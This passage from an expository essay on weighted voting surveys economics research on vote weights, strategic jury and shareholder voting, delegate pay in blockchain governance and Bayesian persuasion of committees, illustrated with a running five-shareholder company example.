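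Weights based on average stakes also don't reflect the occasions when a member cares unusually strongly. Suppose the first partner's $3,000 gain is an average of two equally likely amounts, $1,000 and $5,000. If the partner is alone in favour and would gain $5,000, the firm should move, since the others together would lose only $4,000. Deciding by the true amounts would raise the average gain from $1,625 to about $1,688, but the partner would always claim $5,000.

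Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, prove that without payments, dictatorship is the only incentive-compatible rule that is also fully efficient. Under any other rule that adds up reported feelings, at least one member does best by reporting the most extreme ones possible. This is consistent with Azrieli and Kim's result, because they compare a rule only with others that give members no reason to lie. Kikuchi and Koriyama also allow members' preferences to be correlated, and cite earlier work by Schmitz and Tröger in which correlation can make some other rule better than simple majority.

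Members can sometimes show how much they care by accepting a penalty, such as lost time or effort. Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, gives the examples of lobbying and of the papal conclave, where cardinals vote repeatedly until one candidate has two-thirds of the votes. Penalties are a loss to the group, so the committee has to weigh them against better decisions. If the strength of members' feelings varies little, the best rule has fixed weights and no penalties. If it varies enough, the best rule uses penalties to reveal who cares most and gives their votes more weight.

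A third option can also make members more honest. Kim (2013) shows in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* that, when members are alike in advance and there are at least three options, an incentive-compatible rule that uses strength of feeling can outperform any rule based only on rankings. With three options, members can give their second choice a little support or a lot. More support helps it beat the worst option but may also help it beat their favourite, so exaggerating carries a risk that it doesn't carry in a yes-or-no vote.

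It is also hard to compare one member's stakes with another's. Azrieli measures them by what members would be willing to pay, which makes a rich person's mild preference count for more than a poor person's urgent need. Ancient Rome gave richer citizens more weight on the grounds that they had more to lose. Barberà and Jackson avoid the problem in their block model by counting every citizen's gain or loss as 1, but this leaves out the differences in stakes that motivate the view.

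### What equal votes cost

Many people object to unequal votes on principle. In *Gray v. Sanders*, a 1963 case about Georgia elections, Justice William O. Douglas of the US Supreme Court wrote that political equality can mean only "one person, one vote". Azrieli calculates how much of the members' total expected gain a committee gives up by weighting all votes equally, without trying to refute the objection. Members gain their stake when they get their way and lose it when they don't, so tossing a coin would give an expected total of zero.

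For the company, suppose that the shareholders' stakes match their shares, at 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and that each is equally likely to be for or against. Each one's expected gain is then its stake multiplied by its chance of being decisive. Rule A, the best rule for these stakes, gives a total of

3 × 7/8 + 4 × 1/8 = 3.125

With one vote each, every shareholder is decisive with probability 3/8, and the total expected gain is 7 × 3/8, or 2.625, which is 16% less than with unequal votes. But only the large shareholder benefits from unequal votes. Its expected gain rises from 1.125 to 2.625, while each small shareholder's expected gain falls from 0.375 to 0.125. Unless the small shareholders are compensated, they have good reason to prefer equal votes even though the total is smaller.

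Azrieli proves that the loss from equal votes grows as stakes become more unequal, provided that all members are equally likely to be in favour. The loss is smaller when most proposals are very popular or very unpopular, since equal and weighted votes then usually give the same result. If each shareholder favoured 80% of proposals, the loss in the company's case would fall to 4.4%. The loss is greatest when one member has nearly everything at stake and the others are almost indifferent. It is then 62.5% in a committee of five and about 99% in a group of 10,000.

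*Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) proposes a compromise that the leader of a Jewish community in Moravia used in the seventeenth century. A motion needs both a majority of the members and a majority of the weight, which might depend on members' financial contributions. In the company, the large shareholder would need two partners instead of one, and the four small ones could still win together. The total expected gain would be 2.875, halfway between rule A and equal votes. The drawback is deadlock when the large shareholder and one small one face the other three.

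A committee that adopts unequal votes may also find them hard to keep. *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2016) found that only a few weighted rules would survive a vote held under the rule itself.

### Treating members alike without counting heads

A voting rule can treat members equally and still take account of how strongly they feel. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, consider a homeowners' association that must treat its members alike but can ask them how much they care. They call a rule anonymous if swapping two members' reports never changes the result. They prove that with two members, the best anonymous rule is a simple count that requires either one or two votes in favour. With three or more, a rule that uses strength of feeling is sometimes better.

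In their three-member example, two high-stakes members each have an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 100 from a proposal, while the third has an equal chance of gaining or losing 1. If the committee can only count votes, it should require unanimity, because a single opponent will often be someone who would lose 100. The expected total gain is then 21/8, or 2.625.

The better rule also passes the proposal when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises the expected total to 5. To keep members honest, it must pass the proposal after some reports that should never occur, including one in which all three members claim they would lose 100. Otherwise, the low-stakes member could block any proposal by claiming a loss of 100. Under this rule, the proposal passes a quarter of the time whatever that member reports.

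The rule formally treats all members alike, but the low-stakes member has no influence over how often proposals pass. In this example it does as well as openly giving the decision to the two high-stakes members and requiring both to agree. The proof also gives every member a small chance of every possible gain or loss, which changes the totals only slightly. The rule is unlikely to satisfy people who object to unequal votes because they want equal influence.

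It would also be difficult to use in practice. Members must know how likely each possible gain and loss is for everyone else, and honesty is a member's best choice only if the others are honest too. Azrieli and colleagues note that if honesty had to be best whatever the others did, it would lose its advantage over counting votes.

### More weight for those who lost the last vote

A committee that votes repeatedly can change the weights from one vote to the next, so that no one has a permanent advantage. Hans Gersbach earlier proposed that only the members who lost the first vote take part in the second. In *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026) think this replaces a tyranny of the majority with a tyranny of the minority. They would let the first-round winners vote again with a weight α between 0 and 1, while the losers keep a weight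 of 1.

In Biard and colleagues' example, five members vote on two unrelated projects and α is 0.6. Four members favour the first project and one opposes it. In the second vote, the four winners have a weight of 0.6 each and the loser has 1, so a side needs more than 1.7 of the total 3.4. It still takes three members to win, because the loser and one winner have only 1.6 together, while any three winners have 1.8. The loser therefore gains no influence, although Biard and colleagues write that it gains significant influence. It would gain influence only if α were below one half. Between a quarter and a half, the result is rule A with the loser as the large shareholder, and below a quarter the loser decides alone.

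In the model, losing the first vote doesn't give a member more at stake in the second, because everyone's gain or loss from the second project comes from the same distribution, independently of the first. Equal weights therefore give the largest expected total from that project, so the case for reweighting depends on some other reason to care who loses twice. Biard and colleagues cite earlier work that found benefits from a losers-only second vote when members dislike risk. They also consider members who are unhappy when others lose both votes, and report that this concern widens the range of α for which their rule beats both simple majority and the losers-only vote.

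Reweighting also gives members a reason to vote against a project they want. If one of the four supporters in the example does this in the first vote, the project still passes by three votes to two, and that supporter keeps full weight. That supporter and the original opponent then hold 2 of the 3.8 votes, enough to win the second vote together. If votes on the second project are coin tosses, the supporter's chance of being on the winning side rises from 69% to 75%, while each of the three who voted honestly has a 62.5% chance. Biard and colleagues show that it is an equilibrium for just enough supporters to vote for the first project and for the rest to vote against it. If two of the four voted against it at once, the project that all four wanted would fail.

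## Do members inform themselves and vote as they believe?

A shareholder who only wants a proposal to pass has no reason to vote against it. Members are less likely to vote honestly when they all want the committee to get the answer right. In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out that such a member may do better by voting against its own judgment. Its vote matters only when it is decisive, and if it is decisive, the member can infer something about what the others believe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) write in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* that a rational member should presume that its vote is decisive.

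### When being decisive is evidence

Suppose the company uses rule D with a quota of six, so the three shareholders with two votes each must all agree to pass a proposal, and the fourth is a dummy. Good and bad proposals are equally common, and each of the three is right about a proposal 70% of the time.

One of them thinks a proposed acquisition is bad. If either of the others votes against it, the acquisition fails whatever this shareholder does, so its vote matters only if both of the others are in favour. If they are voting honestly, two judgments favour the acquisition and one opposes it. The odds that it is good are then

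0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.3/0.7 = 7/3

or 70%. The shareholder should vote in favour, although its own judgment is that the acquisition is bad.

If all three reasoned like this, everything would pass and nobody could learn anything from a vote in favour. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out what happens instead, using the example of a jury that must be unanimous to convict. In equilibrium, members with an unfavourable judgment vote in favour just often enough to make one another indifferent between voting for and against. Each of the three shareholders would vote in favour 31% of the time when their own judgment is unfavourable.

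| | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass | How often the company is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of six, honest voting | 34.3% | 2.7% | 65.8% |
| Quota of six, strategic voting | 50.1% | 14.1% | 68.0% |
| Quota of four, honest voting | 78.4% | 21.6% | 78.4% |

Strategic voting makes the company slightly more accurate, but it undermines the main purpose of unanimity, which is to keep bad proposals out. Adding members makes the problem worse. With very many such shareholders, a unanimity rule would pass about 23% of bad proposals and only 53% of good ones, whereas a simple majority would almost never be wrong. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* reports Feddersen's view that unanimity gives jurors "perverse incentives".

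*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains the failure by ranking jurors according to how strongly their evidence points to guilt. Under unanimity, the verdict depends on the least convinced juror. A large jury is reliable only if the deciding juror's evidence clearly differs between guilty and innocent defendants.

Members can't always learn something about a proposal from the fact that their vote is decisive. Under rule A with a quota of four, a small shareholder is decisive if the large one is in favour and the three other small ones are against, or the reverse. If everyone is right 70% of the time, the probability of this is 12.2% whether the proposal is good or bad, so the shareholder can go by its own judgment. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that honest voting is an equilibrium whenever the two options are symmetric and the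 rule treats votes for and against alike. This result applies to all four of the company's rules at a quota of four, even if the worst judge holds the most votes.

### The best weights and the best equal votes

When the options aren't symmetric, whether members vote honestly depends on the voting rule. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich take honest voting to mean that members follow their own judgment of the proposal and let the quota account for how common good proposals are. They compare the first-best rule, which uses log-odds weights, with the second-best rule, which is the best rule with equal votes.

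Under the first-best rule, honest voting is an equilibrium. If one member could improve the committee's decisions by voting in some other way, the designer could have made the same improvement by counting that member's honest votes differently, so the rule would not have been the best one.

The argument fails for the second-best rule because the designer couldn't have made that change while keeping votes equal. If only a fifth of proposals are good in the earlier company with one good judge (90%) and four fair ones (70%), the first-best rule, rule A with a quota of five, is right 93.7% of the time. With one vote each, the best quota is four of the five shareholders, which is right 91.0% of the time if everyone votes honestly.

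An ordinary shareholder who thinks a proposal is bad can still have reason to vote for it. Under the equal-vote rule, its vote is decisive when exactly three of the other four shareholders are in favour. That split is ten times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, which just outweighs the rarity of good proposals and the shareholder's own judgment, so the proposal has a 52% chance of being good. This shareholder should therefore always vote in favour, which raises the company's accuracy to 91.1%. The best judge has no such reason to ignore its own judgment, which is strong enough to outweigh what being decisive implies.

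It is the least competent members who may gain by voting against their judgment, since equal votes give them more influence than their judgment deserves. A member who votes the same way regardless of its judgment effectively sets its own weight to zero. Sometimes this helps only if several members do it together. If good and bad proposals are equally common, no shareholder acting alone can improve on honest voting under equal votes. But if two of the ordinary shareholders always vote in favour and the other two always vote against, their votes cancel out and the best judge decides. This raises accuracy from 89.0% to 90.0%, still below the 91.7% of rule A.

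Abstention can in effect give a member half a vote. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich consider a committee of two members who are right 65% of the time and three who are right 80% of the time, in which the weaker two should have half the weight of the others. If all five have equal votes and vote honestly, the committee is right 89.0% of the time. This rises to 89.6% if the weaker two cancel each other out. If the weaker two instead vote in favour when they think the proposal is good and abstain when they think it is bad, with ties counting as rejection, the committee reaches the first-best rate of 90.2%.

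Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that if votes must be equal, the same quota is best whether all, some or none of the members vote strategically. The proof assumes that members either favour or oppose a proposal. If they can also be more or less sure, the best quota may depend on whether they vote strategically.

### Who does the work?

The discussion so far has assumed that members get their information without effort. If becoming better informed takes work, each member does that work alone, while everyone shares the benefit. A member whose vote rarely decides the outcome has little reason to make the effort.

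In *Weighted Voting and Information Acquisition in Committees*, Takagi (2018) studies members who differ only in how many votes they have. If information is free, equal votes are best, as the competence view implies. If information takes effort or money to acquire, giving one member extra votes may be worthwhile even if that member is no more able than the others, because a member who decides the outcome more often has more reason to become informed.

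In Takagi's example, five members vote under rule A. Each is right 60% of the time without effort, or 80% of the time if it pays 0.05 for better information. Every member loses 0.5 if the committee decides wrongly. When a member's vote is decisive, better information makes the right decision 0.2 more likely, which is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to that member. A member should therefore pay only if its vote is decisive more than half the time.

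- With one vote each and no one informed, every member is decisive 35% of the time. Nobody pays, and the committee is right 68.3% of the time.
- Under rule A, the large member is decisive 84% of the time and pays. Each small member is decisive 9% of the time and doesn't. The committee is right 80.5% of the time.

Part of the improvement comes from giving the informed member more votes. If one member were informed but everyone had one vote, the committee would be right 75.2% of the time. If all five members were given the better information, the committee would be right 94.2% of the time with equal votes but only 88.1% under rule A.

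Takagi finds that unequal votes are best only at some intermediate costs of information. When information is cheap enough, members with equal votes buy it, and when it is too expensive, nobody does. In the example, if the cost is between about 0.035 and 0.084, the large member pays under rule A, but nobody would pay under equal votes. Between about 0.084 and 0.1, only a dictator would pay.

Takagi suggests that unequal votes at the IMF, which critics call unfair, may improve its decisions in this way. But the argument requires the member with the most votes to share the others' goals, and it assumes that members can estimate how often they are decisive.

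### Large shareholders who hold back votes

A large shareholder has another reason to inform itself, because it owns more of the company. But it may still have more votes than its judgment warrants. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2020), in *Blockholder voting*, show that such a shareholder may choose not to cast all its votes, so that they don't outweigh the other shareholders' information.

Suppose all five shareholders in rule A are right 70% of the time and a majority of the votes cast passes a proposal. The company is right 76.6% of the time if the large shareholder casts all three of its votes, but 83.7% of the time if it casts only one, so the large shareholder makes its own shares more valuable by holding back two votes.

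Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's 2017 draft gives the general rule. If the large shareholder is right with probability q and each of the others with probability p, its judgment is worth

ln(q/(1 − q)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

of theirs. This is the ratio of the log-odds weights from the competence view. The large shareholder should cast the largest even number of votes that does not exceed this ratio, because the model uses even numbers to avoid ties. If it is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the ratio is 5.4 and it should cast four votes, however many more it owns.

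When a large shareholder has fewer votes than its judgment merits, it needs the other shareholders' help to give its view enough weight. If they can't tell how it will vote, the best equilibrium is either for everyone to vote honestly or for all the others to abstain. If it announces its position first, some of the others can copy its vote while the rest follow their own judgment. This is better than either alternative, but the shareholders have to coordinate on who copies it.

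US regulators require investment advisers to vote in their clients' interest, and many advisers take this to mean casting every vote. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue that this wastes other shareholders' information. However, having to cast every vote might lead a large shareholder to inform itself, since casting all its votes in ignorance would do more damage than casting only some. This benefit disappears if the shareholder can sell the votes it doesn't want to cast. But it may not want to sell if buyers would take the sale as a sign that it hadn't done its research and offer less.

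Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2021), in *Voting in Shareholders Meetings*, extend the analysis to any distribution of shares and to shareholders whose competence is known only to themselves. They prove that if everyone has at least one vote and can cast any fraction of it, there is an equilibrium that makes full use of everyone's information. In this equilibrium, shareholders cast votes in proportion to the strength of their evidence, using a common scale small enough that even the smallest shareholder has enough votes. The distribution of votes then doesn't affect the accuracy of the decision.

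This seems to make competence weights unnecessary, but the shareholders must all settle on the right equilibrium. There are also bad equilibria, in which everyone votes the same way regardless of their information. Bouton and colleagues add that when voting improves, managers who share the shareholders' goals put forward worse proposals because they trust the vote to reject the bad ones, but this never outweighs the benefit of better voting. The benefit can disappear if managers want even bad proposals to pass but are harmed, such as by a damaged reputation, when shareholders reject one. These managers hold back some bad proposals, and may hold back more when votes can't be divided, because shareholders are then more likely to reject what they propose.

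According to *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021), a committee is more likely to be right if uninformed members abstain than if they delegate their votes to informed ones. Suppose three members are each right 70% of the time, and two uninformed members each give their vote to one of the three at random. A third of the time, both votes go to the same person, who then has three of the five votes and decides alone. Overall, the committee is right 75.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% if the two abstain.

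### Paying delegates to be informed

Some blockchain projects encourage delegation anyway, because few token holders study the proposals. Holders of ada, the token of the Cardano blockchain, can delegate their votes to representatives. In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) ask how a project with a fixed budget should pay such delegates if they care only about their pay.

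In the model, an odd number of delegates each choose an effort x between 0 and ½, and each unit of effort costs a. A delegate's judgment is correct with probability ½ + x, so a delegate who makes no effort is guessing and one who makes the maximum effort is always right. Effort also attracts support from token holders, and a delegate's share of the votes equals its share of the total effort. Everyone can see these shares before voting. The project can't observe whether a proposal is good, so it can base pay only on effort and on who votes with the winning side.

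Beccuti and Schneider compare two ways of dividing the budget. Proportional pay gives each delegate a share based on their voting weight. Delegates have a reason to make an effort, but once they have made it, they earn the same whether or not they vote honestly. Under conditional pay, only delegates on the winning side share the budget, again by weight, and only if that side contains more than half of the delegates. Without this majority requirement, a delegate with 60% of the votes could win alone and take the whole budget.

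If all delegates make the same effort and the others vote honestly, conditional pay makes voting honestly strictly better for a delegate than voting dishonestly, because the delegate wants to be in the majority and the majority is more likely to be on the correct side. Conditional pay can also increase effort, since a better-informed delegate is more likely to be in the majority. The table gives the paper's example of three delegates, with a budget of 1.2, a cost of 1 per unit of effort, and good and bad proposals equally common.

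| | Proportional pay | Conditional pay |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each delegate | 0.267 | 0.317 |
| How often the committee is right | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Each delegate's pay minus the cost of effort | 0.133 | 0.083 |

Conditional pay rewards agreement, though, and delegates can agree on the wrong answer. If the others always vote to reject, each delegate does best by rejecting too. In another equilibrium, all three do their research and then vote for the opposite of what they find. They make the same effort and earn the same pay as they would by voting honestly, but the committee is right only 8.8% of the time.

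Conditional pay also has a less accurate honest equilibrium, with a lower effort of 0.267, which delegates would choose because all of them are better off there. With the same budget and cost, the increase in effort shrinks as committees grow, falling from 19% for three delegates to 4% for seven and disappearing by 21.

### What no payment rule can do

Beccuti and Schneider prove that if good and bad proposals aren't equally common, no payment rule can make honest voting strictly best for every combination of efforts. In their model, an honest delegate votes for the option it thinks is more likely to be right after accounting for how common good proposals are.

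Suppose that a quarter of proposals are good, and that three delegates choose efforts of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The second and third delegates are each right 70% of the time. When one of them judges a proposal to be good, the chance that it is good is only 44%, so both reject every proposal if they vote as they believe. The first delegate is right 80% of the time. A proposal that this delegate judges to be good has a 57% chance of being good, so the delegate should accept the proposals it judges good and reject the others.

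Since the other two always reject, the first delegate's pay depends only on its own vote. For honest voting to be strictly best, accepting would have to pay more than rejecting after a favourable judgment and less after an unfavourable one. But the project can't see the delegate's judgment, so the pay for each vote can't depend on that judgment. The best a payment rule can do here is pay the same for both votes. Conditional pay does worse because it gives the first delegate nothing for accepting and 3/7 of the budget for rejecting.

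Honest voting is still strictly best in equilibrium, where delegates choose equal efforts, but a project can't rely on it if some delegates work harder than others.

The budget sets another limit. No delegate will work at a loss, so the total cost of effort can't exceed the budget B. If 2n + 1 delegates share the work equally, and good and bad proposals are equally common, then under any payment rule

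accuracy ≤ ½ + (B/a) × (2n)! / (n! n! 4ⁿ) ≈ ½ + (B/a) / √(πn)

The factor after B/a is the chance that 2n coin tosses split evenly, which also appears in Penrose's square-root law. A delegate's effort improves the decision only when that delegate is decisive. The budget buys the same total effort however many delegates there are, but each delegate in a larger committee is less likely to be decisive, so the same effort achieves less. With the budget and cost in the table, a committee of 101 delegates can be right at most 59.6% of the time, and one of 1,001 at most 53.0%. If one kind of proposal is more common, a large committee does little better than always choosing the option that is usually right.

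The limit comes from spreading the money evenly. In the example, enough effort to make one delegate always right would cost 0.5, less than half the budget. The theorem doesn't rule out paying a few delegates to make most of the effort, which Takagi's argument for unequal votes would also support.

### Do people reason from being decisive?

Early experiments seemed to show that they do. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000), groups of three and six people acted as juries. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

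Later studies also found strategic voting, with exceptions. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found it even when they didn't tell people how reliable their information was. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and found less of it than the theory predicts. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found behaviour consistent with strategic reasoning in several versions of the jury game but not in another, perhaps because that version required people to interpret counterintuitive strategies. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe report that the strategic model predicts behaviour fairly well, although some of their results suggest a mixture of strategic and sincere voters.

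But people can vote against their information for other reasons. Under unanimity, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, and some jurors may vote to convict because they don't want to be responsible for the decision. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports an experiment that tested the reasoning itself. Between 50% and 80% of people failed, depending on how much feedback they received.

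In the test described in Esponda and Vespa's 2012 draft, a computer draws a ball from a jar of red and blue balls. The participant votes for red or blue without seeing the ball, and two computers that can see it also vote. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a probability that the participant knows. The participant wins $2 if the majority vote matches the ball's color.

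The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. The best vote is therefore always blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. Working this out requires no difficult calculation or guessing about other people, yet 79% of participants failed to vote this way after many rounds without feedback, and 50% failed with detailed feedback.

Esponda and Vespa then let new participants see the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed. When those who had succeeded then voted without seeing the computers' votes, 79% failed. People have more trouble learning from votes they must imagine than from votes they have seen. Aina, Amelio and Bruett similarly find that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative than actual ones.

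These results are a good argument for choosing weights that make honest voting best, because the committee then loses nothing if its members never think about whether their votes are decisive. They also make some strategic predictions more plausible than others. Small shareholders are more likely to copy a well-informed large one than ordinary members are to cancel out each other's votes in a secret ballot, because the shareholders have heard an announcement they can respond to and the members must work out the need for themselves.

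Whether members work harder when they are more likely to be decisive also matters for Takagi's argument. *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar prediction about elections in which voting is costly. Participants were more likely to vote when they expected their side to have a bigger lead, although their votes were then less likely to matter. If committee members decide in the same way how much research to do, giving them extra votes may not make them better informed.

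There is less evidence from real companies. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite a 2009 study by Maug and Rydqvist, who found signs of strategic voting in the overall results of shareholder meetings. To test whether large shareholders hold back votes for the reason the theory gives, researchers would need records of how each shareholder voted, and the existing data are far from adequate.

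## Can an outsider with information steer the committee?

Committees often get their information from someone who wants a particular decision. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the examples of jurors, who see the evidence that a prosecutor chose to collect, and shareholders, who read reports that the chief executive commissioned. The members may be fully aware of the bias and still have no better information.

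In Kerman and Tenev's example, a chief executive wants the company to buy a start-up whether or not the purchase is profitable. The shareholders want to approve it only if it is. They think it has a 1/3 chance of being profitable, and each will vote for it if that chance rises to at least 1/2. Without further information, they would reject it.

The executive commissions an evaluation and decides in advance how to report its findings to shareholders. The shareholders know this method, and the executive can't depart from it later. Economists call choosing such a method information design, or Bayesian persuasion.

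### One report for everyone

If the report were always accurate, the company would approve the acquisition a third of the time. The executive can do better with a report that is always favourable when the acquisition is good and sometimes favourable when it is bad. Let x be the chance of a favourable report on a bad acquisition. After a favourable report, the chance that the acquisition is good is

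(1/3) / (1/3 + 2x/3)

This is at least 1/2 as long as x is no more than 1/2. The executive therefore sets x at 1/2, and the company approves the acquisition with probability

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The calculation comes from a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The shareholders know that half of the favourable reports are wrong, but after a favourable report, approval is still no more likely to be wrong than rejection. But they gain nothing from the evaluation, because they make the right decision two-thirds of the time, as they would if they rejected everything without reading the reports.

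The result is the same however the company distributes its votes, because shareholders who read the same report and need the same degree of certainty all vote the same way.

### Different messages for different shareholders

In Kerman and Tenev's model, the executive writes to each shareholder privately, in effect recommending a yes or no vote. They first assume that shareholders vote sincerely, so each one follows a yes recommendation if, based on its own letter, it considers the acquisition at least 50% likely to be good.

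If the acquisition is good, the executive should send everyone a yes. This gets good acquisitions approved and makes a yes more believable. If the acquisition is bad, the executive has to limit who gets a yes, because a shareholder will follow a yes only if it receives one on at most half of bad acquisitions. The executive should therefore send a yes only to the members of one minimal winning coalition, chosen at random, and a no to everybody else, since that coalition's votes are enough for approval.

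What remains is to choose the probability p(T) of picking each minimal winning coalition T when the acquisition is bad. If π is the prior probability that it is good, the executive's problem is to

maximise the sum of p(T) over all minimal winning coalitions

subject to one constraint for each member:

sum of p(T) over the coalitions that contain the member ≤ π/(1 − π)

The probabilities also can't add up to more than one. This is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. In the example, the limit π/(1 − π) is 1/2.

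Under rule A, suppose the executive picks each pair of the large shareholder and a small one with probability 1/8. The large shareholder then receives a yes on half of bad acquisitions, which is its limit. Each small shareholder has used up only 1/8 of its own limit of 1/2, so the executive can also pick the four small ones together with probability 3/8. Bad acquisitions then pass with probability 4/8 + 3/8 = 7/8, and the overall chance of approval is

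1/3 + 2/3 × 7/8 = 11/12

No other scheme can do better. Each shareholder supports a bad acquisition at most half the time, so a bad acquisition gets at most 3.5 of the seven votes on average. Approval takes four votes, so at most 3.5/4, or 7/8, of bad acquisitions can pass.

The same count works for rules B and D if we use their minimum integer weights. For B these are 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a quota of three, and for D they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a quota of two. The table gives the results for sincere shareholders. Its last column is calculated from the approval rates.

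| Rule | Who receives a yes when the acquisition is bad | Bad acquisitions that pass | Chance of approval | How often the company is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Large holder with each small one, 1/8; four small ones, 3/8 | 7/8 | 11/12 | 41.7% |
| B (3, 2, 1, 1) | Largest holder with each other one, 1/6; the other three, 1/3 | 5/6 | 8/9 | 44.4% |
| D (2, 2, 2, 1) | Each pair of two-vote holders, 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 50.0% |
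| C (4, 1, 1, 1) | The dictator, 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 66.7% |

Under rules A, B and D, the shareholders would make better decisions if they ignored the letters and rejected every acquisition, since two-thirds are bad.

Under the scheme for rule A, each pair accounts for 1/7 of the bad acquisitions that pass, and the four small shareholders together account for 3/7. These are the same probabilities that satisfied Montero's condition for payoffs proportional to weight, which is an unexpected link to the price view of votes. The calculation is the same for an executive who has to spread false recommendations evenly as for bargainers who have to spread their offers evenly.

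### Why the letters must be coordinated

Reporting to members privately does not by itself help an outsider win approval. In *Persuading Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) give the example of a government that wants a three-member committee to ban cars on certain days. Each member has one vote, two votes are enough to pass the ban, and everyone thinks it has a 30% chance of being beneficial. With a public study, the committee approves the ban 60% of the time. If three biased researchers study the question independently and each reports privately to a different member, approval falls slightly, to 58%.

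The government can raise the figure to 75% by coordinating what it tells the members. When the ban is harmful, one member chosen at random always learns the truth, and the other two receive the same biased report. These messages mislead either exactly two members or none, whereas independent studies sometimes mislead only one, which isn't enough, and sometimes all three, which is one more than needed.

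Independent letters would also be no better for the company's executive than a public report. If each shareholder had a separate 50% chance of receiving a yes on a bad acquisition, half of bad acquisitions would pass under any of the four rules, because half of all coalitions win. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds that private persuasion never helps the sender and may hurt. Kerman and Tenev group this result with others on independent messages.

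### Do equal votes make persuasion easier?

Suppose the dictator under rule C gives one vote to a small shareholder, which produces rule B. Votes are now more equal, and the chance of approval rises from 2/3 to 8/9. If the largest shareholder then gives another vote to a one-vote holder, the result is rule D. Votes are more equal still, but the chance of approval falls to 5/6. The second transfer turns the remaining one-vote holder into a dummy. The executive gains nothing from a dummy's support, so there is one fewer person among whom to spread false recommendations.

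A large shareholder without a majority may not make it any harder for the executive to get the acquisition approved. If seven shareholders had one vote each, the executive could get approval with probability 11/12, the same as under rule A. Kerman and Tenev prove that this is the highest probability a sender can achieve with seven votes and a quota of four.

A large shareholder does make more difference if it is harder to convince. Kerman and Tenev consider committees whose members start with different beliefs, using a rule equivalent to B. Suppose the largest shareholder thinks the acquisition is good with probability 2/9, while the executive and everyone else think 1/3. Solving the linear programme with this tighter limit gives a 79.4% chance of approval instead of 88.9%. If the sceptic is one of the other shareholders instead, the chance falls only to 84.1%.

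The largest shareholder's doubts therefore harm the executive twice as much as another shareholder's, which matches their minimum integer weights of two and one. The largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index is three times that of each other shareholder, so the price view is a better guide here than the index.

### What a veto does

In rule C, the executive gets no benefit from private letters, because no acquisition passes without the dictator's vote and the executive can get the dictator to approve a bad one only half the time. The same argument applies to any rule with a veto player. Kerman and Tenev prove that when members vote sincerely, public communication is the best the sender can do if and only if someone has a veto.

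The second half of the theorem has a short proof. If nobody has a veto, the committee can pass a proposal whichever single member votes no. A sender can therefore pick one member at random, send that member a no and send everyone else a yes. Each of the n members receives a yes in n − 1 of the n cases, so the sender can mislead a winning coalition n/(n − 1) times as often as with a public report. For the five shareholders in rule A, this crude scheme passes 5/8 of bad acquisitions, compared with half under a public report.

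The quota can matter more than the distribution of votes. If the company raises its quota from four to five, the largest shareholder gains a veto under rules A and B, and the chance of approval drops to 2/3. Under rule D, any three shareholders can then win, so nobody has a veto and the executive can still get a 7/9 chance of approval.

Kerman and Tenev apply the theorem to the United Nations Security Council. A lobbyist gains nothing by approaching members separately about a substantive resolution, because the permanent members can veto it. On procedural questions, which no member can veto, separate messages would raise the chance of approval from 2/3 to 8/9 if the members started with the company's beliefs. At the IMF, the United States can likewise block major decisions, but no single member can block everyday ones.

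Without a veto, larger committees are easier to steer. With 101 members, one vote each and a bare majority to win, the chance of approval would be 99.3%, because the executive could spread the misleading letters so widely. But *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) proves that under unanimity, adding a member can never help the sender.

A shareholder can also create vetoes by not voting. If the large shareholder in rule A announces its abstention before the executive writes any letters, the four small ones must all agree, so each has a veto and approval falls back to 2/3. Kerman and Tenev give a similar example for the rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1].

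### When shareholders think about being decisive

The scheme for rule A has a weakness. If the acquisition is good, the executive sends everyone a yes, so no single vote matters. If it is bad, the executive sends a yes only to a minimal winning coalition, so every recipient's vote is decisive. A shareholder who receives a yes can work out that its vote matters only if the acquisition is bad, so it should vote no.

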